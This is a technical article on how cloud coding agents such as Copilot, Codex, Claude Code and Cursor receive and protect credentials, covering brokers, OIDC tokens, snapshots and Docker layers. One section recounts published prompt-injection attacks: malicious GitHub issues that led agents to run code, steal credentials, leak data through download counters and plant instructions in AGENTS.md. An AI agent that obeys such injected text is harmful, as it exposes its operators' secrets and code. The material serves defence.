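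Other software has trouble with the proxy itself. Some programs have their own list of trusted certificate authorities and reject the broker's certificate even after an administrator has installed it. Others ignore the usual proxy settings, as the `fetch()` function in Node.js does by default. An administrator can redirect their traffic at the network level, but the programs still have to trust the certificate. Anthropic also says that Bun, a JavaScript runtime and package manager, has known problems with its security proxy.

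Failures can be hard to diagnose because the credential is not visible from inside the sandbox. In *Getting Copilot to work in Docker Sandboxes*, DamirArh (2026) describes following Docker's instructions, but GitHub Copilot reported that authentication had failed. Docker listed the secret as stored, and the command that supplied it printed a GitHub token. Finding and fixing the cause took considerable time. This is one person's experience, but a less patient developer might have pasted the token into the sandbox instead.

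Finally, a broker collects credentials in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Vyskočil and colleagues cite the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, in which malicious code in the software package tried to steal keys for language models. LiteLLM is one of the tools Anthropic suggests for adding credentials outside the sandbox. A team that installs such a tool to protect its agents' keys may give a compromised package access to all those keys. Where credentials are stored also affects how many people a breach would harm. Someone who broke into one developer's Docker keychain would get that developer's secrets, whereas a breach of Anthropic's credential store could expose the GitHub access of many customers.

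## GitHub Copilot cloud agent: access to one repository and one branch

By default, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in one repository and can push to one branch of it. Anthropic leaves it to a repository's owners to limit which branches Claude can push to. Copilot's defaults are narrower than those of Codex or Claude Code, but they cover only the access that GitHub grants. Customers often have to add their own secrets, and Copilot can read most of these the whole time it is working.

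### From the request to the merge

In the example task, the developer might open an issue about the failing test and assign it to Copilot. GitHub then limits the agent at several points:

1. Only someone with write access to the repository can start the agent.
2. GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and the agent can push to no other branch. If the developer had mentioned `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent would push to that pull request's branch instead.
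3. The agent can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly. It can perform only simple push operations, which remain subject to the repository's own branch protection rules.
4. The pull request starts as a draft. Copilot can't mark it as ready, approve it or merge it, and the developer who asked for it can't approve it either.
5. GitHub Actions workflows, the repository's automated jobs, don't run on the new code until someone with write access approves them.

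The approval in step 5 prevents the problem described in the Claude Code section, where a changed automation file could run as soon as someone pushed it. The approver should still read any such changes first, because approving them runs code that nobody has merged. Repository administrators can turn off the approval step.

The clearest statement that the agent is confined to one repository is in *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training page from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, which says the agent "can't access other repositories". Another Microsoft training page, *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, describes the sandbox's access to the repository as read-only. If so, a separate GitHub service presumably makes the push, which would explain why the agent can't run the push command itself. The training material and GitHub's documentation differ on who opens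 the pull request, but in both a person decides whether to merge it.

Revocation is harder to confirm. GitHub's advice to enterprise administrators covers both the token Copilot receives for a session and the separate token that setup steps use, but it gives no lifetime for the session token and doesn't mention revoking it when the session ends. GitHub's page on the agent's risks doesn't mention revocation either. The session token is narrow in scope, but a customer who needs proof that it stops working when the session ends would need to ask GitHub.

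### The four kinds of GitHub credential

An organisation that builds its own agent doesn't get Copilot's session token, so it has to choose a credential. A Copilot customer also has to choose one if the agent needs something outside its repository. GitHub offers four main kinds of credential.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | GitHub attributes actions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can reach, within broad categories of permission | Until an expiry date its owner chooses, or indefinitely | The owner |
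| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories belonging to one person or organisation, with separate read and write permissions | Until an expiry date its owner chooses, within any limit the organisation sets | The owner |
| Installation token | The repositories and permissions of an app's installation, or a subset | One hour | The app |
| Workflow token | The repository that contains the workflow, with permissions from its settings and the workflow file | One job | GitHub Actions |

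A classic token is a poor choice for an agent because a developer who wants the agent to read one private repository has to give it read and write access to all their private repositories. A fine-grained token solves this problem, but GitHub still attributes the agent's actions to the developer, so someone investigating an unexpected push can't easily tell whether the developer or the agent made it.

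An installation token comes closest to a per-task credential. A service outside the sandbox requests one for the example task like this, with invented names:

```
POST /app/installations/1234/access_tokens
Authorization: Bearer <signed proof of the app's identity>

{
  "repositories": ["billing-service"],
  "permissions": {"contents": "write", "pull_requests": "write"}
}
```

GitHub returns a token that expires after an hour, together with a list of the repositories and permissions it covers. The request can only narrow the access the organisation has already granted the app. Its `repositories` and `permissions` fields are both optional. Without `repositories`, the token covers every repository in the installation, and without `permissions`, it has every permission the app has. A developer who forgets these fields will notice nothing wrong, because the agent works just as well with the broader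 token.

The token request cannot limit access to one branch. The `contents` permission covers commits, branches, releases and merges across the whole repository, so this token could push to `main`. An operator who wants Copilot's one-branch limit has to set branch rules in the repository, or keep the token outside the sandbox and have another service push for the agent. The operator can also leave out the separate `workflows` permission, which an app needs to change automation files.

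The service proves the app's identity with a private key, which is a standing credential. Anyone who steals that key can request tokens for everything the app can reach, so the key should never enter the sandbox. A run that lasts longer than an hour needs a new token partway through, so the service has to stay available during the run.

Attribution affects code review as well as record-keeping. When an app opens a pull request, the app is its author. If the repository requires one approval from someone other than the author, the developer who instructed the agent may be able to approve the result alone. GitHub blocks this for Copilot, but an organisation that builds its own agent would have to require a second reviewer or add a similar check.

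An app that needs to act as the user can exchange the user's unrestricted token for one limited to chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub will still attribute the app's actions to the user. A token roughly like this would have limited the damage from the Codex branch-name attack.

### Getting the private package

Copilot can clone the repository in the example task, but it can't install the private package if the package is in a second repository, because it can access only the first. An outside registry wouldn't accept GitHub's token. The developer has to supply another credential and decide what it can do and which runs receive it.

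The credential should be able to read this package and nothing else. If the project installs the package directly from the second repository, a fine-grained personal token with read access to that repository's contents is enough. If the package is in a registry, the best credential depends on which tokens the registry offers. GitHub's own package registries have traditionally required a classic token outside workflows, and a classic token for reading packages works on every package its owner can see. A team can limit that access by creating the token from a separate account that can see only this package. Someone who stole the token could then read only this package, which is already on the agent's disk.

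GitHub stores credentials for Copilot as "Agents secrets", which are separate from the secrets that ordinary workflows use. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, a repository administrator can add a secret for a single repository, and an organisation owner can share one with all repositories, all private and internal ones, or a selected list. GitHub introduced organisation-level secrets in May 2026, according to its *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Before then, customers had to configure every repository separately. GitHub gave a token for an internal package registry as an example of what organisations wanted to share.

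If the whole organisation shares the package token, a prompt injection in any repository could expose it, even one that never uses the package. Limiting the secret to selected repositories avoids most of this risk. If 12 repositories need the package, one organisation secret limited to those 12 gives the same access as 12 separate copies, and an owner can replace it in one step after a leak. For the example task, where one repository needs the package, a repository-level secret containing a read-only token is the best of these options.

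Copilot automatically receives the repository-level secret for every task in the repository, including correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation, so even this secret isn't a per-task credential.

A team can sometimes avoid storing anything. Copilot's setup steps, which a team defines in a file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, have a workflow token whose permissions the file can set:

```yaml
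permissions:
  contents: read
  packages: read
```

A setup step can use this token to download the package if the package is on GitHub's registry and its owner has given this repository's workflows access. The token lasts only for the job, but a setup step can leave it in a configuration file, as in Codex. This is one reason to keep the token's permissions to a minimum, as GitHub advises.

Storing an app's private key as an Agents secret is much more dangerous than storing a read-only credential for one package, because the agent could read the key and use it to request tokens for the app's entire installation. A setup step could use the key to request a fresh installation token for each run, so the package token would expire after an hour, but that wouldn't stop the agent from requesting more tokens.

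### Secrets that stay readable

GitHub supplies Agents secrets as environment variables to both the setup steps and the programs that Copilot runs afterwards, so Copilot has no equivalent of Codex's setup-only secrets. A team can have the setup steps install the package before the agent starts, but the token will remain in the environment after the agent no longer needs it. Ordinary Actions secrets don't help, because GitHub withholds them from the setup steps as well as the agent.

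This arrangement suits the test database better than Codex's original design did, because a read-only password stored as an Agents secret is still available when the test runs. The agent can also read the password, so a local database with harmless test data is still safer.

GitHub masks secret values in Copilot's session logs, but the secrets remain in the environment. Masking generally matches the exact value, so if a program encodes a secret before printing it, the encoded form may appear in the log.

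If an Agents secret's name begins with `COPILOT_MCP_`, GitHub passes it only to MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. An MCP server could hold the database password and run queries for Copilot, but, as with Anthropic's workaround, the failing test wouldn't use the server.

The firewall is the main protection against theft for all other Agents secrets. By default, it allows GitHub's hosts and a recommended list that includes the package registries of popular programming languages. When it blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that made the request. Organisation owners can stop individual repositories from adding destinations. A rule can allow a single path on a host rather than the whole host.

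GitHub says the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to MCP servers or setup steps. As in Codex, a malicious package installed during setup could therefore read a secret and send it anywhere. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack might bypass the firewall.

Secrets can also persist after a Copilot session stops. In June, GitHub (2026) released cloud sandboxes in public preview as an alternative to running sessions on GitHub Actions, with the same policies as the cloud agent. When a user stops a sandbox session, GitHub saves a snapshot. Resuming the session restores its files and environment variables, and may restore any secrets they contained. Deleting the session also deletes the snapshot, so deleting a finished session is safer than stopping it. GitHub Actions is the better choice for the example task because it supports setup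 steps and can use private networking to reach the database.

### Agents in a team's own workflows

Copilot cloud agent often runs on GitHub Actions, but GitHub decides who can start it and what its session token allows. Many teams also run other coding agents on GitHub Actions, for example to sort new issues. These teams write the workflow files themselves, so they choose the trigger, the token's permissions and the secrets. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, so a workflow that passes new issues to an agent lets strangers write part of the agent's prompt.

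Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could start an attack that ran code on the vendors' machines or stole credentials. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the vendors couldn't blame careless customers, because Meged tested the agents in the vendors' own repositories with default settings.

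In all three products, one part of the software treated something as safe, and a later part with more privileges relied on that judgement. Claude Code checked commands before running them, but it treated as harmless a command that could start another program. Meged used this to steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. After Anthropic patched the flaw and removed the agent's shell access, he extracted secrets through commands that Claude Code approved automatically. His last method leaked data through the public download counters of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A list of permitted hosts may therefore not prevent leaks, because even a download request can carry information out.

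Anthropic issued several patches. GitLab's security advisory lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fix for CVE-2026-54316. Standard installations updated automatically, but teams that pinned their workflow to an older version have to update it by hand.

Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but a command could still read them from the process that had started it. This matters for Copilot's MCP secrets too, because hiding a value from one process helps only if that process can't inspect the others on the machine. MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-12537*, which credits Meged and a second researcher, concerns a different attack route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a malicious configuration file that could run code on the host before the sandbox started. INCIBE lists a severity of 10.0 out of 10 on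 the current scale and 7.8 on the previous one, so the 10.0 in press reports depends partly on the version of the scale.

Google responded by changing how Gemini CLI handles folder trust when no person is present. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) warns that this change may break existing workflows. Google evidently thought the old default was dangerous enough to justify that risk.

OpenAI's flaw was in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues by running Codex twice in the same workspace, the second time with more privileges. An attacker could make the first run write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, which the second run loaded as trusted. OpenAI moved the two runs into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Copilot also reads instruction files from the repository, and GitHub recommends requiring a specific team's approval for any change to them.

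All three vendors have fixed the flaws that Meged reported, but similar workflows are common. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with comparable configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Not all of them are necessarily exploitable. Novee advises the repositories' owners to review their workflows and limit the tokens' permissions.

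### What the workflow token can do

The workflow token's permissions determine much of the damage from such an attack. An agent that labels new issues needs to read the issue and write the label, so its workflow file could contain only this:

```yaml
permissions:
  issues: write
```

If a file lists any permissions, GitHub gives the token almost no others. An attacker who stole this token could tamper with issues until the job ended but couldn't change the code. With `contents: write`, the attacker could push malicious code, which might reach everyone who installs the project.

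The permissions list doesn't affect other secrets that the workflow passes to the agent. A Claude Code workflow, for example, usually needs a key for Anthropic's API, which an attacker could use at the team's expense until someone revoked it. The workflow should therefore hold no other secrets, and the team should run the agent in a separate job from anything that publishes releases.

Copilot's defaults would have blocked the first step in Novee's attacks, because they exclude users without write access. GitHub has since added automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person requesting each task. By default, automations ignore events from users without write access. Changing that setting lets those users' text into the prompt again, so a team that does so should select only the tools the automation needs.

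Administrators can also set default permissions for workflow tokens across an enterprise. GitHub recommends reviewing these defaults before enabling Copilot, although they don't affect Copilot's own session token. Developers can set different permissions in each workflow file, so an organisation has to read those files to know what its agents' tokens can do.

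## Cursor's identity tokens: cloud credentials issued for one run

GitHub creates a workflow token for each job, so nobody has to store one, but the token works only on GitHub. For a database or package registry elsewhere, the teams in the earlier cases had to create a key, store it with the vendor and remember to replace it. Cursor's cloud agents don't need a stored key if the service accepts proof of identity instead. The agent's machine obtains a signed token that identifies the run, and a cloud provider exchanges it for temporary credentials. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, lists the feature as new on 8 August 2026. Devin's *Cloud Authentication with OIDC* describes the same method for another cloud coding agent.

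### The fixed keys that identity tokens replace

In September 2026, Hush Security published a study of about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents. These files contain the settings an agent needs to connect to MCP servers, including places for credentials. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12% of those places held a literal secret. Among credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Among those with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default.

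Hush found the files by searching public GitHub repositories for the filenames that major coding agents use. It then separated literal values from safer alternatives, such as references to environment variables or a secret manager. Hush judged whether a literal value was a secret by comparing it with known key formats and measuring its randomness. Because 55% of the secrets matched no vendor's format, it also had to use clues such as length and the name next to the value.

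The researchers did not try to log in with the credentials they found, so some may have stopped working, and the scope figures presumably reflect what each type of credential usually allows. GitHub's search also omits forks and limits the results of each query, so Hush treats its figures as lower bounds. The figures cover only public files, and private repositories could be better or worse.

Hush examined the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found 243 in which a secret had been deleted from the current file but remained in an earlier commit. A fixed key left there works until someone revokes it, whereas a temporary credential would normally have expired long before a stranger found it.

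### The exchange, step by step

Cursor's tokens follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. A token is a small document whose fields are called claims. An issuer signs it with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so anyone can check that the token is genuine. Accepting identities from an outside issuer in this way is called identity federation.

Before the first run, an administrator registers Cursor as an identity provider in the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The administrator also creates a role, which is a set of permissions, and a trust rule for who may use it. According to Cursor's *OIDC tokens*, a run then obtains credentials like this:

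1. The agent sends a request to a Unix socket, a connection point that programs on the same machine can use. The request names the token's audience, meaning the service that will receive it.
2. Cursor fills in the claims about the run, signs the token and returns it. The token is valid for five minutes.
3. The agent sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service and names the role it wants.
4. AWS verifies the signature and the issuer, and compares the audience and the subject, the claim that says whom the token represents, with the role's trust rule.
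5. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

The agent has to make these requests itself, and Cursor tells developers to put a link to the instructions in their prompt. Install scripts can also use the socket, so a registry that accepts AWS credentials could supply the private package without a stored token. Anthropic's broker can't do this during setup.

### A trust rule for the example task

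Suppose that the test database runs on AWS and accepts temporary AWS credentials in place of a stored password, as Amazon's managed PostgreSQL service can. The team has a Cursor environment that it uses only for the repository with the failing test. The trust rule could look like this, with invented identifiers:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "CursorTestDatabase",
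    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::210987654321:oidc-provider/api.cursor.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "api.cursor.com:sub": "environment_id:456",
        "api.cursor.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Principal` entry names the issuer, `aud` is the audience and `sub` is the subject. Cursor normally puts the user's ID in the subject, so the agent has to add `"sub_claim": "environment_id"` to its request to get the environment's ID there instead. A separate policy sets the role's permissions, which for this task should only allow connecting to the test database as a read-only user.

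### Why checking the issuer is not enough

Every Cursor customer's agents get tokens from the same issuer, `https://api.cursor.com`. If the rule had no `sub` condition, anyone with a Cursor account who knew the role's name and the AWS account number could have an agent assume the role. The `aud` condition would not stop them, because Cursor lets the agent request any audience.

Cursor's sample rule is almost this broad. It accepts any subject that matches `user:*`, which covers every run by a Cursor user at any company. Cursor tells readers to tighten the rule with an exact subject, but an administrator who copied the sample unchanged would have a working role that Cursor users at other companies could also use.

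Customers have made this mistake with other vendors. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* recounts that in 2023 several groups of researchers found companies whose rules for GitHub Actions did not check the subject. Any GitHub user could have written a workflow that assumed those companies' roles. Researchers later found the same problem with Terraform Cloud, Microsoft Defender and GitLab. Anthropic now warns customers that if they connect Claude Tag, its agent for team channels, to their cloud accounts, they must check that each token's subject belongs to their organisation.

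AWS now rejects new or modified rules for certain shared issuers if the rules don't check the claim that identifies the customer. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists these issuers, including GitHub, GitLab and Terraform Cloud. That version of the list predates Cursor's tokens, so an administrator should find out whether AWS has added Cursor. Even if it has, AWS might still accept a rule with `user:*`, which checks the subject only loosely.

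### Narrowing access by team, repository or run

Cursor's tokens include claims for all three, but AWS can match only their audience and subject. AWS's *Create an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity provider in IAM* confirms that its token service ignores custom claims. In February, AWS (2026) began supporting extra claims from Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle, but not from Cursor. Cursor's `sub_claim` setting partly solves this because it can put the ID of a team, organisation or environment in the subject.

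| Claim | What a rule can limit access to | Can AWS check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`, by default | One user or service account | Yes |
| `team_id` | One team | Yes, if the agent requests it as the subject |
| `environment_id` | One Cursor environment | Yes, if the agent requests it as the subject |
| `repo_urls` | An exact set of repositories | No |
| `branch_name` | One branch | No |
| `cloud_agent_id` | One cloud agent | No |
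| `turn_id` | One turn of an agent's work | No |

An environment used for only one repository is therefore the closest an AWS rule can get to a repository limit. A service run by the company could check the other claims before issuing a credential. It should use `repo_urls` rather than `repo_url`, which names only the main repository even if the agent has several. It should also refuse a token without `repo_urls`, because a missing list means Cursor doesn't know all the repositories.

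Limiting access to one run is harder, because nobody knows the agent's ID until the agent exists. The company's service would have to get the ID after the run starts, then approve it. With AWS alone, Cursor issues the token for one run, but every run that matches the rule can use the same role.

AWS can also include the token's subject in its log entry for the exchange. With the rule above, the entry would identify the environment but not the developer or the run. E2B's *workload identity* describes a better format, in which the subject contains both the customer's project and the particular sandbox execution. An AWS rule can match the project, and the log can still show which execution used the role. Warp's *cloud providers* describes another solution for Warp's agents, which is to put the run's ID in the AWS session name.

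Cursor also offers a simpler connection to AWS, in which a role in Cursor's own AWS account takes on the customer's role. AWS checks an "External ID", which is the same for the whole team, as kkchau learned in the forum thread *Create Cursor cloud agent with AWS IAM roles without Bedrock*. This check therefore can't distinguish between the team's members or environments. Mistakes in this setup are at least easy to notice. In *Cursor AWS Sts:AssumeRole not working for cloud agents*, gdemesa reported that AWS refused the connection when the team's ID was entered instead of the External ID.

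### Proving an identity without a credential

Any system that issues credentials on request must verify who is asking, and the usual proof is another credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "bootstrap paradox". An administrator could place a starter key on every machine, but that key would then need protection. Codex's private-network setup, for example, uses a reusable Tailscale key that admits the machine for every task.

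Cursor doesn't need a starter key on the virtual machines it manages. It creates each machine and knows which run it is for, so a request from that machine's socket is enough to identify the run. The agent can't choose a different identity, because Cursor fills in the token's claims. The customer has to trust Cursor to do this correctly. Anyone who obtained Cursor's signing key could impersonate any customer's agents.

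Companies that run Cursor's agents on their own machines can have a controller request a token and check the agent and its owner before creating the machine or supplying any credentials. The controller needs a standing key to claim work from Cursor. Someone who stole that key could claim the team's pending tasks, within the key's repository limits, and obtain tokens naming the team members who started them. Cursor therefore advises customers to keep the key on the controller.

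Surapani and colleagues propose separating a machine's starting identity from its authority to act, so that the starting credential can't give access to everything. The starting identity proves only which workload is making a request. The system grants authority later, after evaluating the user, the policy and the particular action requested.

Cursor's tokens achieve part of this. A token gives no access until AWS accepts it, and the customer decides what the role allows. But AWS accepts or rejects the token without knowing whether the developer asked for a database fix or a spelling correction. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that services lack a widely adopted way to express an approved purpose in a form they could enforce. Their proposal comes from a review of 89 sources rather than a test of a working system, so it is unclear how well the full separation would work in practice.

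### What malicious code can do with a token

A malicious package in the example task could request its own token, because Cursor's socket accepts requests from any process that can reach it. Cursor acknowledges this and advises customers to give a role only the permissions they would give the whole run. A managed machine can request about 25 tokens a minute, far more than an attacker needs.

The attacker could then exchange the token for AWS credentials and copy them elsewhere. By default, Cursor's agents have internet access and run all terminal commands without approval. An administrator can restrict outgoing traffic to listed sites, but the list has to include AWS's token service for the exchange to work. An administrator can also make the role's permissions depend on the caller's network address. Cursor publishes the addresses its agents use, but it changes them occasionally and recommends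 against relying on them as the main protection. Checking the address also wouldn't exclude an attacker using their own Cursor agent.

These credentials are readable in the sandbox, unlike a brokered key, but they expire on their own. The stored database password in the Codex and Copilot cases may not expire.

### Why a short life is not a narrow scope

The token's five-minute limit applies only to exchanging it for AWS credentials. Those credentials last between 15 minutes and the role's maximum, so they may still work after the run has ended. During the run, malicious code can also keep requesting new ones. Even 15 minutes is long enough to delete the production database if the role allows it.

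AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents, and session policies, which reduce a role's permissions for one session. With Cursor, however, the agent requests the credentials. AWS's *STS / Client / assume_role_with_web_identity* lists the policy and the duration as settings in that request, so malicious code could leave out the policy and ask for the longest session. The administrator should therefore put the limits in the role itself. A company that wants different limits for each task needs a trusted service outside the sandbox to exchange the identity token for credentials.

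### Services that accept only fixed keys

Many of the services that agents use don't support this exchange. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools need long-term API keys because the underlying services don't support OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. Astrix's *state of mcp server security 2025* (2025) found that 53% of the MCP servers it studied relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. That was a year before Cursor introduced its tokens, and some services now accept identity tokens. OpenAI, for example, exchanges identity tokens from AWS for its own access tokens.

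A team can use a temporary role to fetch a fixed key from a secret store, so the key doesn't have to be in Cursor's settings. But the agent can still read the key after fetching it, and the key remains valid after the AWS session expires. If the example task's private package comes from a registry that accepts only a fixed token, a broker like Anthropic's would protect the token better, provided the broker works during installation.

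## Cursor's environment snapshots: how secrets get into a saved disk and how to remove them

When a registry accepts only a fixed token, the script that installs the private package has to use that token, and package managers and git can easily write it to a file. Cursor saves the disk after the install script finishes and starts later agents from the copy. A token left in a file therefore reaches all of those agents, as it can through Codex's shared cache.

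### What Cursor saves, and when

Cloning a large repository and installing its dependencies can take many minutes, so Cursor does this work before anyone submits a task. The result is what Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds* calls a Build, a snapshot from which a machine can start. For the example task, a Build goes like this:

1. Cursor starts the Build on a schedule, at a user's or an agent's request, or because someone changed the environment's configuration or secrets.
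2. It creates a machine from the environment's base, which is either a saved snapshot or the result of a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image.
3. It clones the repository's default branch and runs the install command, which downloads the private package.
4. It copies the machine's disk and records which commit the copy contains.
5. If the installation succeeded, the Build becomes active and new agents start from it.

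The copy contains only files, including the repository and Docker's data directory, so container images and stopped containers carry over. Running processes, exported shell variables and anything else held only in memory are lost at step 4.

A new Build doesn't always start with a clean disk. If its base is a saved snapshot that contains a token, the Build inherits the token. Cursor also tells developers that the install command may run on a disk that an earlier run prepared, so fixing the install script to stop writing a token may leave the old copy in place.

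Switching to a Dockerfile does not always replace the old disk. In the forum thread *Terrible cloud agent experience*, a user kept getting an old environment instead of the image defined in the Dockerfile. According to the reply, Cursor's setup wizard may have written a snapshot's ID into `environment.json`, the environment's configuration file. While that ID was there, Cursor started agents from the snapshot and skipped the Dockerfile.

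### Two tokens that outlive their variables

Suppose the team stores an npm token and a GitHub token with Cursor, and the install script contains these lines:

```bash
echo "//npm.example.com/:_authToken=${NPM_TOKEN}" >> ~/.npmrc
git config --global \
  url."https://${GITHUB_TOKEN}:x-oauth-basic@github.com/".insteadOf \
  "https://github.com/"
npm ci
unset NPM_TOKEN GITHUB_TOKEN
```

The first command adds the registry token to `.npmrc`, npm's configuration file. The second makes git rewrite every GitHub address to include the GitHub token, so git can download private dependencies without a password prompt. The user with private Go modules in *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection* needed a command like this.

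In both cases, the shell replaces the variable's name with the token before the command runs, so `.npmrc` and `.gitconfig` contain the tokens themselves. The last line removes the variables from the shell but doesn't change either file.

Infisical, a company that sells a secret manager, warns in *Secure Secrets Management for Cursor Cloud Agents* that saving a disk with a token in `.npmrc` also saves the token. However, the install script it recommends writes `.npmrc`, runs `npm install` and never deletes the file. A team that copied this script today would save the token in every Build. Infisical's method for other secrets is better because it fetches them when the agent starts and passes them to one process without writing a file. This method still requires a standing Infisical credential in Cursor's settings. The agent can read that credential, so Infisical sensibly advises limiting it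 to the secrets the agent needs.

The git setting can also override a later login. In July 2026, a user reported in *Cursor Cloud GitHub Auth Broken After Token Expiration* that `git push` kept failing after a successful new login to GitHub. Cursor itself writes a short-lived GitHub token into git's global configuration and refreshes it when the agent works, but not when a user types commands in the terminal. The token had expired, but because it was part of the address, git used it without looking for a newer credential. This was only an inconvenience, but a team's own token in the same place would also override a new login and might be valid for months.

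### Environment variables, runtime secrets and build secrets

Cursor offers three types of stored value, which differ in where the value is present and who can see it.

| Type | Present while the agent works? | Protection from the agent | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Yes | None | Settings and public addresses |
| Runtime secret | Yes, as an environment variable | Redaction in tool results, the transcript, commits and commit messages | Credentials the program needs while it runs |
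| Build secret | No | Available only while Cursor builds the Dockerfile | Package registry tokens |

Redaction replaces a secret's value with `[REDACTED]` wherever Cursor would otherwise show it to the agent. In the forum thread *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, a user reported that an agent had displayed a runtime secret, and Cursor confirmed a known limitation in its redaction. Hogan and Saripalli therefore overstate the protection in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, an article on Cursor's website, when they say redaction prevents the agent from reading secret values "even if it tries".

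Redaction still helps against accidental leaks, such as a test that prints its configuration. But a team should assume that an agent can obtain any runtime secret in its environment, and limit each credential's scope accordingly. Redaction also doesn't alter files on the machine, so if the install script writes a runtime secret into `.npmrc`, the saved disk contains the real value.

Builds can use secrets that belong to a team or an environment, but Cursor adds a user's personal secrets only when an agent starts. Cursor says this keeps them out of shared snapshots. Because this protection depends on timing, it may not cover the initial setup, in which an agent can install the software and save the resulting machine as the base. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* warns that `.env.local` files, where developers often keep passwords, can end up in a snapshot and be available to later agents.

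### Why deleting a file doesn't remove it from an image

Cursor introduced build secrets in May 2026 so that developers could use private registries directly from their Dockerfiles. To see why they help, compare them with a common way of supplying the token, which Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* calls a "classic anti-pattern":

```dockerfile
COPY .npmrc .
RUN npm ci && rm .npmrc
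```

Docker builds an image as a stack of layers. Each instruction that changes files adds a layer containing its changes, and a running container shows all the layers combined. Here, `COPY` creates a layer that contains `.npmrc` and the token. The `rm` command can't change that finished layer. It adds a new layer that marks the file as deleted, which hides it from the running container. Anyone who has the image can still open the earlier layer and read the token.

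A build secret avoids this. The form below follows Cursor's instructions, with an invented script:

```dockerfile
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=NPM_TOKEN,env=NPM_TOKEN,required=true \
    ./scripts/fetch-private-package.sh
```

Docker makes the secret available to this one instruction. When the instruction ends, Docker saves the changes to the image's own files in a new layer. The secret was never one of those files, so the layer contains the downloaded package but not the token. Ordinary build arguments and environment variables are unsuitable for secrets because, as Docker's *Build secrets* warns, they persist in the final image.

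Even with this protection, Docker will still save the token in the image layer if `fetch-private-package.sh` writes it to `.npmrc` and leaves the file there. Deleting the file within the same instruction is safe, because Docker creates the layer only after the instruction has finished.

Of Cursor's three types of secret, the build secret suits the example task best. But Cursor builds the Dockerfile before it clones the repository, and it advises against copying the whole project into the image. The team therefore has to download the private package separately, perhaps into npm's cache, and have the install script use that copy. To use a newer version of the package, the team would have to build a new image, just as it would have to repeat the preparation with Codex.

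Unlike an image, a disk snapshot contains the filesystem only as it was at the moment of saving, so a file deleted earlier no longer appears. Its contents may partly survive in unused parts of the disk until other data overwrites them, and a process with administrator rights might be able to recover them. This is another reason to avoid writing the token to disk at all.

### What scans of published images have found

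Nobody seems to have published a measurement of secrets in coding agents' snapshots, which are private. But researchers have scanned many public container images, which people make in much the same way, by running installation commands and saving the result.

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) examined the 52,895 images in Docker's public registry that the most downloads depend on. TruffleHog, a secret scanner, reported at least one secret in 76.9% of them. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,100 from TruffleHog's 4.9 million detections and classified each one by hand. Only three were plausible live credentials, one of them an access token that an application had written to its log. About 60% were package checksums and operating-system data, and the rest included test files and documentation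 examples.

The sample suggests that widely used images contain far fewer secrets than the scanner reports, though still some. At the sample's rate of three in 1,100, about 13,000 of the 4.9 million detections would be secrets. That estimate is rough because it relies on three examples and some detections may be repeats. TruffleHog verified 2,209 of its detections as live credentials, but Kapelinski and colleagues left testing the three secrets from the sample to future work.

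In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) wanted to know which leaked credentials still worked. They searched more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, favouring popular ones and those linked to large companies. They scanned individual layers, so they could recover secrets that later layers had deleted. Their format-based search found 98,816 candidates, more than half of them in seven files of application data. For the types of credential they could check, they sent harmless requests to the services and confirmed that 199 were valid, including 29 GitHub tokens. The true number is probably higher, because they could not check many other types.

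Two of their finds closely resemble the tokens in the install script above. In an image from a semiconductor company, `.git/config`, a repository's own configuration file, contained a GitHub token with no expiry date. Other images contained tokens for a private registry of Python packages, which an attacker could have used to steal packages or replace them with malicious ones.

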